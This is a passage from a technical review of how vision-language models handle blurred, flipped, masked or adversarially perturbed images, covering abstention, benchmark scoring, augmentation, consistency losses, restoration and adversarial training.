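| Case | Can the old answer stand? | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Blur makes 37 and 87 look alike | Possibly, but the image can't settle it | Lower confidence, or abstention if errors are costly |
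| Mirror flip, question about left and right | No | Changed answer |
| Colour inversion, question about colour | No, if the question is about the picture as shown | Changed answer |
| Mask over the queried object | Only if the surroundings give it away | Abstention, or an answer with lower confidence |
| Question answerable from text alone | Yes | Same answer, same confidence |

### When 37 could be 87

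Suppose the first digit on the blurred price tag fits a 3 and an 8 equally well. Then only general knowledge of prices can help decide between 37 and 87. If 37 is three times as common as 87 for this kind of product, the right confidence in "37" is 75%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is $c$ times the reward for a right one, and abstaining scores zero, answering is better than abstaining only when confidence is above $c/(1+c)$. At $c = 3$ the threshold is 75%.

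Keeping the original labels on blurred images doesn't necessarily teach a model false certainty, because a large training set would contain blurred 87s as well as blurred 37s. If the model can't tell them apart and three quarters of them are 37s, the fine-tuning loss is lowest when it gives "37" a probability of 0.75. But if the model can tell them apart by something else, such as a shelf it has memorised from the clean copy, it can become nearly certain on the training photos without reading the digits, and may be just as certain on new ones.

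Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured how much fog it takes before an image no longer gives five small VLMs enough evidence to identify an object. They added synthetic fog to 1,000 photographs, drew a red box around one object in each, and asked the models to pick its name from four options. They set the strength of the fog with a visibility distance $V$ in metres, so that an object $z$ metres away keeps a fraction $e^{-3.912\,z/V}$ of its contrast. At $V = 15.6$, an object 5 metres away keeps 29% and one 20 metres away keeps less than 1%, so the same foggy photo can show enough to answer a question about the nearer object but not the farther one.

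Qwen3-VL-2B identified 97% of the objects at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 74% at 15.6 metres and 25%, the chance rate, at 3.9 metres. The five fog severities of ImageNet-C correspond to visibilities of roughly 55 to 110 metres, and the models' accuracy at all five stayed within 5 percentage points of their accuracy on clean images. Keeping the label under standard fog is therefore safe when the task is to name a fairly large object, but not necessarily when it is to read a small price tag.

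Qwen3-VL-2B remained confident even when it was guessing, giving its chosen option an average probability of 0.81 at a visibility of 1.95 metres. Adding an option to abstain helped, but the wording mattered. At 7.8 metres the model chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions, but only 53% when the option read "I don't know". SmolVLM2, another of the five models, chose the longer option on 96% of clean photos, which is no more useful than never abstaining.

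Models predict, in general terms, that degrading an image will lower their accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), 24 of 25 models predicted that their accuracy would fall under blur. For nearly every model, though, the other models' average drop in accuracy was a better forecast of its actual drop than its own prediction.

### Flips and inverted colours

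A mirror flip should leave the answer alone if the question is which animal is in the photo, and switch it if the question is which side the animal is on. Questions about sides call for equivariance, which means that the output changes in step with the input:

$$f(T(I), q) = \tau\big(f(I, q)\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's answer and $\tau$ swaps "left" and "right".

VLM-RobustBench doesn't swap "left" and "right" in the answers when it flips an image, because the accuracy formula of Saxena and colleagues keeps the original label for every alteration. A model that answers every left-right question correctly on both versions would therefore score 100% on those questions before the flip and 0% after it. If those questions made up 5% of the test, the model's measured accuracy would fall by 5 points even though its answers were correct, while a model that ignored the image and guessed from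 the wording would lose no points.

The scoring probably counts some correct answers as failures, though it's unclear how much of the 6.9-point loss under mirror flips this explains. Mirrored writing is also harder to read, and any loss from that is a weakness in the model. Rescoring the questions about sides with "left" and "right" swapped in the answer labels would separate the two effects.

Saxena and colleagues also recommend flips for training, where an unchanged label does more damage. Suppose a training set has as many dogs on the left as on the right, and the trainer flips half of the photos without changing the labels. Of the photos that now show a dog on the left, half are labeled "left" and half "right". Unless something in the photo reveals the flip, such as backwards writing, the model can only guess. The trainer can avoid this by swapping the label when flipping the image, or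 by leaving questions about left and right out of the flipped set.

Colour inversion replaces each colour value $v$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255 with $255 - v$, so a pure red car turns cyan. If the question is about the picture as shown, the right answer is "cyan". If it's about the real car, a viewer who recognises a photographic negative can work back to red, because inversion is reversible. Keeping "red" as the benchmark label implicitly adopts the second reading, and if cyan isn't among the options, a model that answers about the picture as shown can't give its answer. Some of the 10.1-point drop on MMBench under inversion may come from questions like this.

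Converting the photo to greyscale deletes the colours instead of changing them. The grass is probably still green, but the car could be almost any colour, so the model should decline to name it.

### Hidden objects and removed objects

A black mask over a price tag in an image doesn't change the price, but it makes the price unreadable. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), on robots that answer questions about their surroundings, includes a prompt with a rule to abstain if critical evidence is "occluded, too small, blurred, cropped out, or absent". *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) also uses a judge model to check whether the response correctly names the missing evidence, so a blanket refusal would fail.

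When a yes-or-no question asks whether an object is present, "no" has to cover both "it isn't there" and "I can't see". In *Seeing without Looking*, blacking out half of each image raised the share of objects that LLaVA missed from 8% to 22% and lowered its false alarms from 4% to 1%. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" every time and got 50% accuracy because "no" was correct for half the questions. Fauzan and Surya saw the same shift towards "no" in heavy fog, and most of their models rarely abstained on yes-or-no questions, even though they had the option.

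Removing an object with an image editor changes the scene itself, so the correct answer to "Is there a dog?" can change, and the model should give the new answer confidently.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) builds thousands of image pairs by using an editing model to remove one small object. Filters reject a pair if more than a fifth of the pixels changed or if less than half of the changed area lies on the intended object. In one example, the question is "What is the woman pushing?" and the edit removes the stroller. When "none" is among the options, Qwen3.5-9B correctly changes its answer from "stroller" to "none". The main experiments keep the original options, so an edit like this can leave no correct choice. They measure the shift in option probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes, which ranges from 0 for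 no change to 1 for a complete change.

An image editor can alter an image even when it removes nothing. As a control, the researchers had the editor reproduce 500 images without changing their content. When Qwen3.5-9B answered before explaining itself, the reproductions shifted its probabilities by 0.035 on average and changed its top answer in 3.6% of cases. Removing an object from the same images shifted the probabilities by 0.096 and changed the top answer in 9.4% of cases. Roughly a third of the apparent effect of removing an object could therefore come from the editing alone.

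The 90% of answers that didn't change aren't all failures. The pipeline chooses which objects to remove based on the image but not the question, so many of them have no bearing on the answer. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that draw on general knowledge, removing objects that a judge model considered relevant moved the probabilities by 0.18, compared with 0.06 for irrelevant ones. Removing relevant objects should have a larger effect, but using such pairs to train for correct answers would require a new label for each edited image. It would also require checking the edits, since human annotators judged that the task still made sense only 86% of the time.

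### Questions that don't need the image

The question "The tag shows 37 after a discount of 10. What was the original price?" can be answered from its text alone, so blurring the photo shouldn't change the answer, 47, or the model's confidence in it. Training that rewards a model for answering differently when parts of the image are masked would penalise it for correctly giving the same answer.

A question whose answer is merely easy to guess needs different treatment. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, describe a question about what some cows are eating. The correct answer was "grains", but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level of blur, and its explanations relied more on the familiar link between cows and hay as the photo got worse. "Probably hay" would have been a reasonable reply to an unreadable image, but the model also answered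 "hay" when the photo was sharp.

### Too much invariance

When an image changes, a model can be wrong to keep its answer even if the new image is clear. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called a change to an image "nuisance" if the true label stays the same and "semantic" if it doesn't. They argued that image classifiers are too sensitive to nuisance changes and too insensitive to semantic ones. To show the insensitivity, they constructed images that looked like different things but produced exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

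Tramèr and colleagues showed that training against one of these errors can make the other worse. They define an invariance adversarial example as a changed image $x^*$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$, for which

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot.$$

The classifier $f$ keeps its answer although people would now give another.

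Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. Pixel distance is a poor measure of change in meaning, so some harmless changes are larger than $\varepsilon^*$. A model trained to ignore only changes smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ may still answer wrongly after one of these. If it is trained to ignore larger changes as well, it must also ignore the one that altered the label. A better distance would be hard to find. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier could use it to solve the whole task, so finding such a distance is as hard as solving the task.

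Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. An earlier group had proved that its classifier would keep at least 87% accuracy if each pixel's value changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues used an algorithm to alter 100 digits within that limit, trying to turn each into another digit, and asked people to label the results. The classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people no longer read that way.

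Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this error, because the MNIST test set contains no such altered digits. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought robust models closer to human judgement, though they still agreed with people less than a model with no robustness training did. A slight rotation doesn't change which digit an image shows, so a model can learn to ignore it without ignoring anything that matters.

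The same problem arises for any photograph with small objects, because a change that is small relative to the whole image can hide or alter one of them. For example, closing the left side of a 3 in the tens place on a price tag turns it into an 8, which changes only a few pixels but raises the price shown by 50.

Zhou and colleagues found excessive invariance in VLMs that had no special robustness training. They used 197 pairs of images, each with a normal image and a version edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the familiar count for the edited image too. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states could read the correct count from an intermediate layer in about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count,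 showing that the visual information often reached the language model.

They also blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until outlines were indistinguishable. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a corrected version of the POPE questions about objects, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were correct. A drift towards answering "no" would produce this pattern, because models would still be marked right on every question whose correct answer is "no". As Zhou and colleagues note, an unchanged answer can also be justified if enough evidence remains in the blurred image.

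The definition of an invariance adversarial example excludes inputs for which the oracle returns $\bot$, such as the smudged price tag. The classifiers in that work always had to choose a label. A VLM can decline to answer, so if it confidently answers "37" for a grey smudge, it makes a separate error by answering without evidence, even if the price really is 37.

### When the text offers another answer

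Blur can also justify changing an answer if the prompt contains another source. *Which Source Wins?* gives models an image and a text that support different answers, then degrades one in steps while keeping the other clean. It degrades text by randomly deleting or replacing characters.

In its arithmetic tests, the image shows one word problem and the text contains another. In ChartQA-Conflict, a set of 229 items, a chart and a written report give different answers to the same question. The main measure scores an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens by its average log-probability per token, where $q$ includes the text source:

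$$\ell(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, q, a_{<t}).$$

The margin $m = \ell(a_{\text{text}}) - \ell(a_{\text{image}})$ is positive when the model favours the text's answer and negative when it favours the image's.

The table shows the median shift in $m$ towards the clean source from the clean level to the most degraded one. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

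| Model | GSM8K: image degraded | GSM8K: text degraded | Charts: chart degraded | Charts: report degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |

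Every shift is towards the source that is still readable, but the shifts vary greatly in size. For LLaVA-OneVision, degrading the text of a word problem multiplies the relative per-token probability of the image's answer by about 7, while degrading the image changes that relative probability by about 2%. On charts, degrading the image has the larger effect in all six models. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, tested on their written answers alone, show the same pattern on charts.

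The reversal persists after adjusting for how much each kind of damage lowers accuracy. It also persists when a plain table replaces the chart, so the graphics cannot be the only cause. The cause remains uncertain because the arithmetic and chart tests differ in other ways, including whether the two sources address the same question. The probability measure is also limited, since it agreed with the model's written choice only 75% of the time in the arithmetic tests.

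A larger shift isn't always better. When a chart and a report address the same question and the chart becomes illegible, switching to the report's figure is sensible. A loss that ties the model to its clean-view answer would instead train it to keep reporting a figure it can no longer read, even though the prompt contains a legible alternative. When the sources are two unrelated word problems, neither is the correct one to solve, and blurring a source doesn't make it less true. The prompts required a single answer, so the experiments don't show whether the models would have pointed out the conflict or declined to choose.

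## Augmentation: training for the same answer

Many methods for helping VLMs handle poor images train the model to give the same answer for a degraded image as it should give for the clean one. The target answer is either a human label or the model's own output on the clean image. When the model misreads the clean image, training on the label discourages the mistake, while training on the model's own output reinforces it.

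### Two possible targets

Augmentation applies the supervised loss to the degraded view and keeps the original label $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aug}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid T_s(I), q).$$

A consistency loss replaces the label with the model's output on the clean view:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid I, q)\ \|\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid T_s(I), q)\big).$$

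The bar over $\theta$ means that the trainer treats the clean output as a fixed target, so each update changes only the degraded one.

Suppose the model misreads the sharp price tag, giving the wrong answer "31" a probability of 0.8 and the correct answer "37" a probability of 0.2, and gives each answer 0.5 on a lightly blurred copy. For a one-token answer, the gradient of either loss with respect to the raw score for "37" is the predicted probability minus the target probability, and the update moves the score in the opposite direction from the gradient. Augmentation uses a target of 1, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the score rises. Consistency training uses the sharp image's probability of 0.2 as the target, so the gradient is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 and the score falls. Consistency training alone would make the model as wrong on the blurred tag as it is on the sharp one.

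Consistency training needs no labels, and its target preserves the model's uncertainty about the clean image, whereas a label always treats one answer as certain. But a model that ignores images would be perfectly consistent, so trainers usually add a supervised loss on the clean view, which also improves the target as training proceeds.

### From AugMix to mixed captions

AugMix, a 2020 method for image classifiers, combined a label with a consistency loss. It sends a photo through several short random chains of edits, such as rotation and shearing, and blends the results with the original. Besides the supervised loss on the clean photo, it penalises disagreement between the prediction $p_0$ on the clean photo and the predictions $p_1$ and $p_2$ on two blended copies:

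$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_0 + p_1 + p_2).$$

All three predictions move towards their average $m$, so the clean one is no longer a fixed target. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) relates this to earlier semi-supervised methods, including Mean Teacher and Virtual Adversarial Training, which also train for stable predictions under small changes to the input.

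Blending images is harder in vision-language training because each image is paired with text. Methods such as MixGen and its successor RobustMixGen combine two images and also combine their captions.

Other researchers corrupt the images and keep the captions. In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that corrupting a whole dataset indiscriminately can lower performance. Their tool helps an analyst find the images on which corruption does the most harm. They used it to choose 132 photos, added artificial snow, and fine-tuned the captioning model BLIP-2 on them. On 1,000 test images with the same snow at the same severity, the model's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, rose from 1.042 to 1.081. Training on 4,000 snowy images gave 1.080, and training on 132 chosen at random gave 1.078. Selecting the images therefore added almost nothing on this measure,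 and a small number of snowy images was apparently enough to adapt the model to that snow.

### Noise during safety tuning

In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) add Gaussian noise to images during safety training. Each image has a 70% chance of receiving noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.15. Their dataset, Robust-VLGuard, has 2,000 safety instructions and 4,467 general ones. They fine-tune the vision encoder with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and leave the language model unchanged. For MiniGPT-4, they also train the projector.

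They measured helpfulness on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. For safety, they paired images with 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and counted the replies that an automatic classifier rated toxic. The test noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is within the training range.

| Model | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy | Toxic replies, clean (%) | Toxic replies, noisy (%) |
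|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, before | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| InternVL2-8B, after | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, before | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 44.1 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, after | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Toxic replies fell sharply in all three models, but InternVL2 also became less helpful. Noise lowered its MM-Vet score by 5.5 points before tuning and 3.7 points after, yet the tuned model scores lower than the original on both clean and noisy images. A smaller gap can therefore be misleading. Training on VLGuard, an older safety dataset, narrowed InternVL2's gap to 0.3 points, but its scores were much worse on both clean images (42.9) and noisy ones (42.6).

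The comparison with VLGuard doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the two recipes also use different instructions. The protection also didn't extend to every kind of perturbation. When an attacker optimised the pixels, the tuned InternVL2's rate of toxic replies rose to 70.6%, and it fell back to 33.4% only after a diffusion model turned the perturbation into something close to Gaussian noise.

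Safety and preference training might change robustness even without added noise. In *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?* (a 2026 CVPR workshop paper), Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues compared four models before and after such training, using noise, blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression at three severities. Their main measure divides the aligned model's error on corrupted images by the base model's, so a value below 1 favours the aligned model. It was 0.64 for Qwen2-VL-2B, 0.90 for Gemma-3-4B, 1.10 for InternVL2.5-2B and 1.19 for a model they list as Gemma-3-7B.

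These ratios reflect both robustness and general ability. On clean images from GQA, a set of questions about objects and their positions, the Qwen2-VL base model answered 30% correctly and the instruction-tuned version 80%, so the tuned model's error was 0.29 times the base model's. Under corruption the ratio rose to 0.54, which means the tuned model's advantage shrank. The ratios for the two Gemma base models have a similar problem, because these models often fail to follow the question format.

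The two InternVL2.5 versions are the best-matched pair, since both had already learned to follow instructions. Mireku and colleagues report a sample of 50 questions per dataset for this pair, but all 24 GQA accuracies they list by severity are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each came from 10 questions. With 10 questions, the standard error is about 16 points. The aligned version scored 80% on moderately brightened images and 56% on clean ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. Mireku and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it can't settle whether alignment helps or harms robustness.

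### Matching features instead of answers

Training can also encourage consistency earlier in the model, by pulling the encoder's features for the degraded image towards those for the clean one. *RobustVisRAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that answers questions from a collection of document images. A retriever finds the relevant page and a VLM reads it, so blur can make the system fetch the wrong page or misread the right one.

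They add one extra token to each vision encoder to collect information about the damage. This token can read from the image patches, but the patches cannot read from it. One loss makes its final value $d$ similar for pages with the same type of damage and different for pages with different types. A second loss compares the features $z_i$ of each patch on the two views:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[1 - \cos(z_i^{\mathrm{deg}}, z_i^{\mathrm{clean}}) + \big|\cos(z_i^{\mathrm{deg}}, d)\big| + \lambda\,\big\|z_i^{\mathrm{deg}} - z_i^{\mathrm{clean}}\big\|^2\Big].$$

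The first and last terms pull the degraded features towards the clean ones, and the middle term discourages them from carrying information about the damage. After training, the system discards the extra token.

The training pages have 12 synthetic degradations at five severities. To produce unseen damage, Chen and colleagues printed documents and photographed them with blur, low light, low resolution, shadows or damaged paper. Some of these resemble the synthetic operators, but they come from a real camera. The table gives the answering model's accuracy when it receives the correct page, so retrieval errors don't count.

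| Training | Clean | Synthetic damage | Photographed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning on clean and degraded pages | 65.9 | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| RobustVisRAG | 67.3 | 57.9 | 69.0 |

The photographed set contains different documents, so its scores are comparable only within the column. Plain fine-tuning helped a little on the damage it was trained on and not at all on photographs. RobustVisRAG gained about 6 points on both. In the full system, including retrieval, accuracy on photographed pages rose from 43.0% to 55.4%. Without the loss that aligns the features, accuracy reached 45.7%, so that loss accounts for most of the improvement.

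The 4-point gain on clean pages is harder to explain. The answering model's encoder trains only on the feature losses, which don't reward better answers on clean pages. Perhaps some of the "clean" documents are poor scans.

Feature matching can also hurt performance. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters* (ICML 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues found that as corruption got stronger, a model's visual features moved further from their clean values and its scores fell. They then trained on 75,000 clean and degraded pairs to minimise the squared distance between the features. The distance shrank, but the scores got worse, whether they trained the whole encoder, LoRA matrices or separate adapter modules.

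Squared error offers one explanation. When several clean images could have produced the same degraded one, the feature that minimises expected squared error is their average:

$$\hat z = \mathbb{E}\big[z^{\mathrm{clean}} \mid T_s(I)\big].$$

If a blurred tag reads 37 with probability 0.75 and 87 with probability 0.25, the best guess by this measure is $0.75\,z_{37} + 0.25\,z_{87}$. There may be no clean photo that produces this feature, and the language model hasn't learned to interpret it. Li, Xiao and colleagues similarly describe features that end up closer to their targets but outside the range the model can interpret.

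Their remedy keeps the encoder frozen and adds a small trainable adapter to each of its layers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell clean features from corrected ones, while the adapters learn to fool it:

$$\min_{\theta_A}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

The first term pulls each corrected feature towards its clean counterpart, and the second keeps it among features that clean images produce. The training images include photographs and text-heavy pictures, damaged either across the whole image or only on selected objects.

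On R-Bench-Dis, a separate benchmark of degraded images, the score rose from 58.79 to 59.39. Published scores on that benchmark are consistent with a total of 495 questions, so the gain appears to be three questions, well within chance. The adapters also preserved performance on clean images. The more useful result is that squared-error training lowers scores, though this conflicts with RobustVisRAG, whose loss includes the same squared distance and still helps. RobustVisRAG also aligns the direction of the features and works only on documents, and either difference might explain the conflict.

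### Rewarding correct answers on both views

*Consistency as Inductive Bias*, from June 2026, brings the demand for sameness into GRPO. Its method, ConsistRoll, avoids the problem of copying a wrong clean answer by checking both answers against a label. For a group of $n$ rollouts, the model generates $n/2$ from the original image and $n/2$ from an altered one. The method pairs them off, and rollout $i$ on view $v$ earns

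$$r_{v,i} = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}_{v,i}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{both answers in pair } i \text{ are correct and agree}],$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ by default. GRPO then normalises all $n$ rewards together.

Suppose eight rollouts on the price tag form four pairs. Both answers are 37, the correct price, in two pairs, only the clean answer is 37 in the third, and both answers are 31 in the fourth. Four rollouts then receive a reward of 1.5, one receives 1 and three receive 0, including the two that agree on 31. After normalisation, the advantage is 0.90 for each answer in the fully correct pairs, 0.18 for the lone correct answer and −1.26 for each wrong answer. However, the pairing is arbitrary, so the lone correct answer gets a smaller reward only because its partner happened to be wrong.

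On average, this noise cancels. If the model succeeds with probability $p_0$ on the original view and $p_1$ on the altered one, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p_0 + p_1) + \lambda\,p_0\,p_1.$$

Its derivative with respect to $p_1$ is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda p_0$, so training puts the most weight on success on the altered view when the model usually succeeds on the original. Inconsistencies are most likely to be fixable in those cases.

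Zou and colleagues train on geometry problems and mostly use rotation, which keeps all the evidence. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary GRPO averaged 54.9 across their benchmarks. Including rotated images without the bonus, which is plain augmentation, raised the average to 55.4, and adding the bonus raised it to 57.5. That last result used the default $\lambda$, which scored best on the same benchmarks used to report the gain. Other values from 0.1 to 1 averaged 56.0 to 56.4, so a gain of 1 to 1.5 points over GRPO is probably a fairer estimate.

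When noise replaced rotation, the average on mathematics and logic rose from 50.6 to 52.0, compared with 52.8 for rotation. The score on a hallucination benchmark fell from 46.3 to 45.2, while rotation raised it to 47.3. The main experiments measure stability on 754 pairs of original and rotated geometry problems, where the share of pairs with the same result rose from 84.1% under GRPO to 87.5%. They don't test whether the method helps on damaged images, and the results with noise give little reason to assume it. (ROMA penalises inconsistency on degraded images directly.)

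### Restoring the image first

Instead of changing the VLM, an engineer can clean up the image before the VLM receives it. This works even with closed models, whose weights outsiders can't train. A restorer $R$ cannot add information about the particular scene, however. For any restorer that receives only the degraded image,

$$\mathrm{MI}\big(y^*;\ R(T_s(I))\big) \le \mathrm{MI}\big(y^*;\ T_s(I)\big),$$

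where MI is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Restoration can make surviving evidence easier for the VLM to use. It can also turn a grey smudge into a crisp "31", which removes the visible sign that the model should doubt its answer.

*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* trained a separate denoiser for each of 18 corruptions, minimising the squared error between restored and clean pixels. It also corrupted the questions, for example with typos, and used a language model to repair them. Overall accuracy rose by up to 5.5%, according to the abstract. For three of the five VLMs, including Gemini-2.0 Flash, the best combination repaired the question but did not denoise the image.

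After denoising, Gemini lost more accuracy on elastic distortion than any model lost in any other condition. The restored images were still far from the originals, scoring 18.8 decibels on a standard scale of pixel similarity, compared with 30.5 for defocus blur. These denoisers therefore fail on one of the corruptions that VLM-RobustBench found most harmful to VLMs.

The usual objection to restoration is that it optimises appearance rather than meaning. A restorer can achieve a low loss by getting most pixels roughly right, and the few pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8 barely affect the loss. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that external restorers lowered scores across their VLM benchmarks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, restoring pages first raised the full system's accuracy from 42.0% to 42.3% on synthetic damage but lowered it from 43.0% to 40.4% on photographed pages.

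Other results favour restoration. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela et al., 2026) reports that restoration brought robot-control models back to nearly their normal success rates in simulated tasks, even under severe corruption. On R-Bench-Dis, a restorer raised the score of Bagel, an open model that both understands and generates images, from 61.6 to 65.1. So the objection doesn't hold in general. Restoration plausibly works when the damage resembles what the restorer trained on, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than with a camera.

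*CLEAR*, which supplies the Bagel comparison, tries to make image restoration help the model answer correctly. It first tested Bagel on degraded images. It then trained the model to answer directly in the cases it got right, and to generate a cleaner version of the image before answering in the cases it got wrong. The language model reads the generated image in a compressed internal form, without converting it to pixels and back.

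A second stage uses GRPO with a reward that depends mainly on the final answer. The same advantage updates the text and image generation, and no term compares the generated image with the clean original. A smaller part of the reward is higher when the model generates an image and answers correctly than when it skips the image and answers incorrectly. The trained model generates an image for 5% of lightly degraded inputs and 36% of severely degraded ones.

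The average score on severely degraded images across six benchmarks rose from 59.6 to 65.0. The clean score also rose, from 66.9 to 70.3, so 3.4 of the 5.4 points reflect general improvement and about 2 are specific to degraded images. These benchmarks apply the same range of corruptions as the training data, so the model had probably trained on similar damage. On the independently built R-Bench-Dis, the model scored 67.1, answering ten more questions correctly than Bagel with the external restorer.

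A substitution test shows that the generated content matters. When the researchers replaced it with an encoding of the degraded image in the same format, the score on severe damage fell from 65.0 to 62.1. The generated images also scored better on three automatic quality measures after the second stage, and the researchers concluded that visual quality and usefulness go together. But those measures don't compare an image with the original, so a sharp, well-formed 31 would score highly even if the number on the tag was 37.

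### What sameness costs

The most familiar drawback of augmentation is lower accuracy on clean images, but the degraded images aren't always the cause. As a baseline, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their geometry data with an ordinary supervised loss, and its average score on mathematics and logic fell from 50.3 to 41.5. With GRPO on the same data, the average was 50.6. To measure the effect of degradation itself, researchers need to compare against a model fine-tuned the same way on clean images. Robust-VLGuard's results don't include that comparison, so the 3.7 points that InternVL2 lost could come from the safety instructions, the noise or the fine-tuning.

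Transfer between corruptions is limited partly because corruptions damage different things. In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) analyse failures in terms of shape and texture, and argue that explanations based on weak attention to the image overlook this variety. For example, noise adds false texture to a surface but leaves outlines in place, while elastic distortion bends the outlines, so learning to ignore noise gives a model no practice with bent digits. Training on more corruptions helps with those corruptions, but RobustVisRAG's plain fine-tuning baseline trained on 12 and gained nothing on photographed pages.

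The methods require computation at different stages. Robust-VLGuard's tuning takes about three hours on one A100, a data-centre processor. The 18 denoisers and an accompanying image classifier took 76 hours in total on consumer graphics cards, and each additional corruption would need another denoiser. Feature matching requires the encoder to process both views of every training image. ConsistRoll avoids extra generation by splitting its usual number of rollouts between the views.

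After training, RobustVisRAG runs at the speed of the original system, and the manifold-adversarial adapters add 17 milliseconds per image. In the same comparison as the adapters, a separate restorer raised the total time to nearly a second, about five times that of the VLM alone. That delay might be acceptable for an archive that processes scans overnight, but probably not for a robot reacting to its camera feed.

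## Adversarial training: the worst perturbation within a limit

Augmentation degrades images without taking the model into account, so it prepares the model poorly for images altered to mislead it. For example, the random noise used to train Robust-VLGuard's models gave InternVL2 little protection against adversarially optimised pixels. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that harms the current model most, then trains the model to answer correctly despite it. Like augmentation, it trains the model to give the same answer for the original and altered images.

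### The min-max objective

For an image $I$, a question $q$ and a correct answer $y^*$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid I + \delta,\ q)\Big].$$

The perturbation $\delta$ has one entry for every colour value in the image, and the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the largest change, $\|\delta\|_\infty$. With a budget of 4/255, no colour value can change by more than 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) say in *Robust CLIP* that changes of 2/255 are invisible, while a person looking closely might notice changes of 4/255.

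Training alternates between two steps. The inner search holds the weights fixed and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, pulling any change that exceeds the limit back within it. The outer update then holds the altered image fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, so the search has to start again after each update. A common choice is ten search steps per image, which makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

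Random noise of the same size does far less harm. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Suppose they all affect the loss equally and their effects add up. If each value moves by 4 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, typically leaving a total of about 390 times the effect of one value (the square root of 150,000). If each moves by 4 in the harmful direction, the total is 150,000 times the effect of one value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes the weakness of neural networks to nearly linear behaviour of this kind. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the adversarially altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

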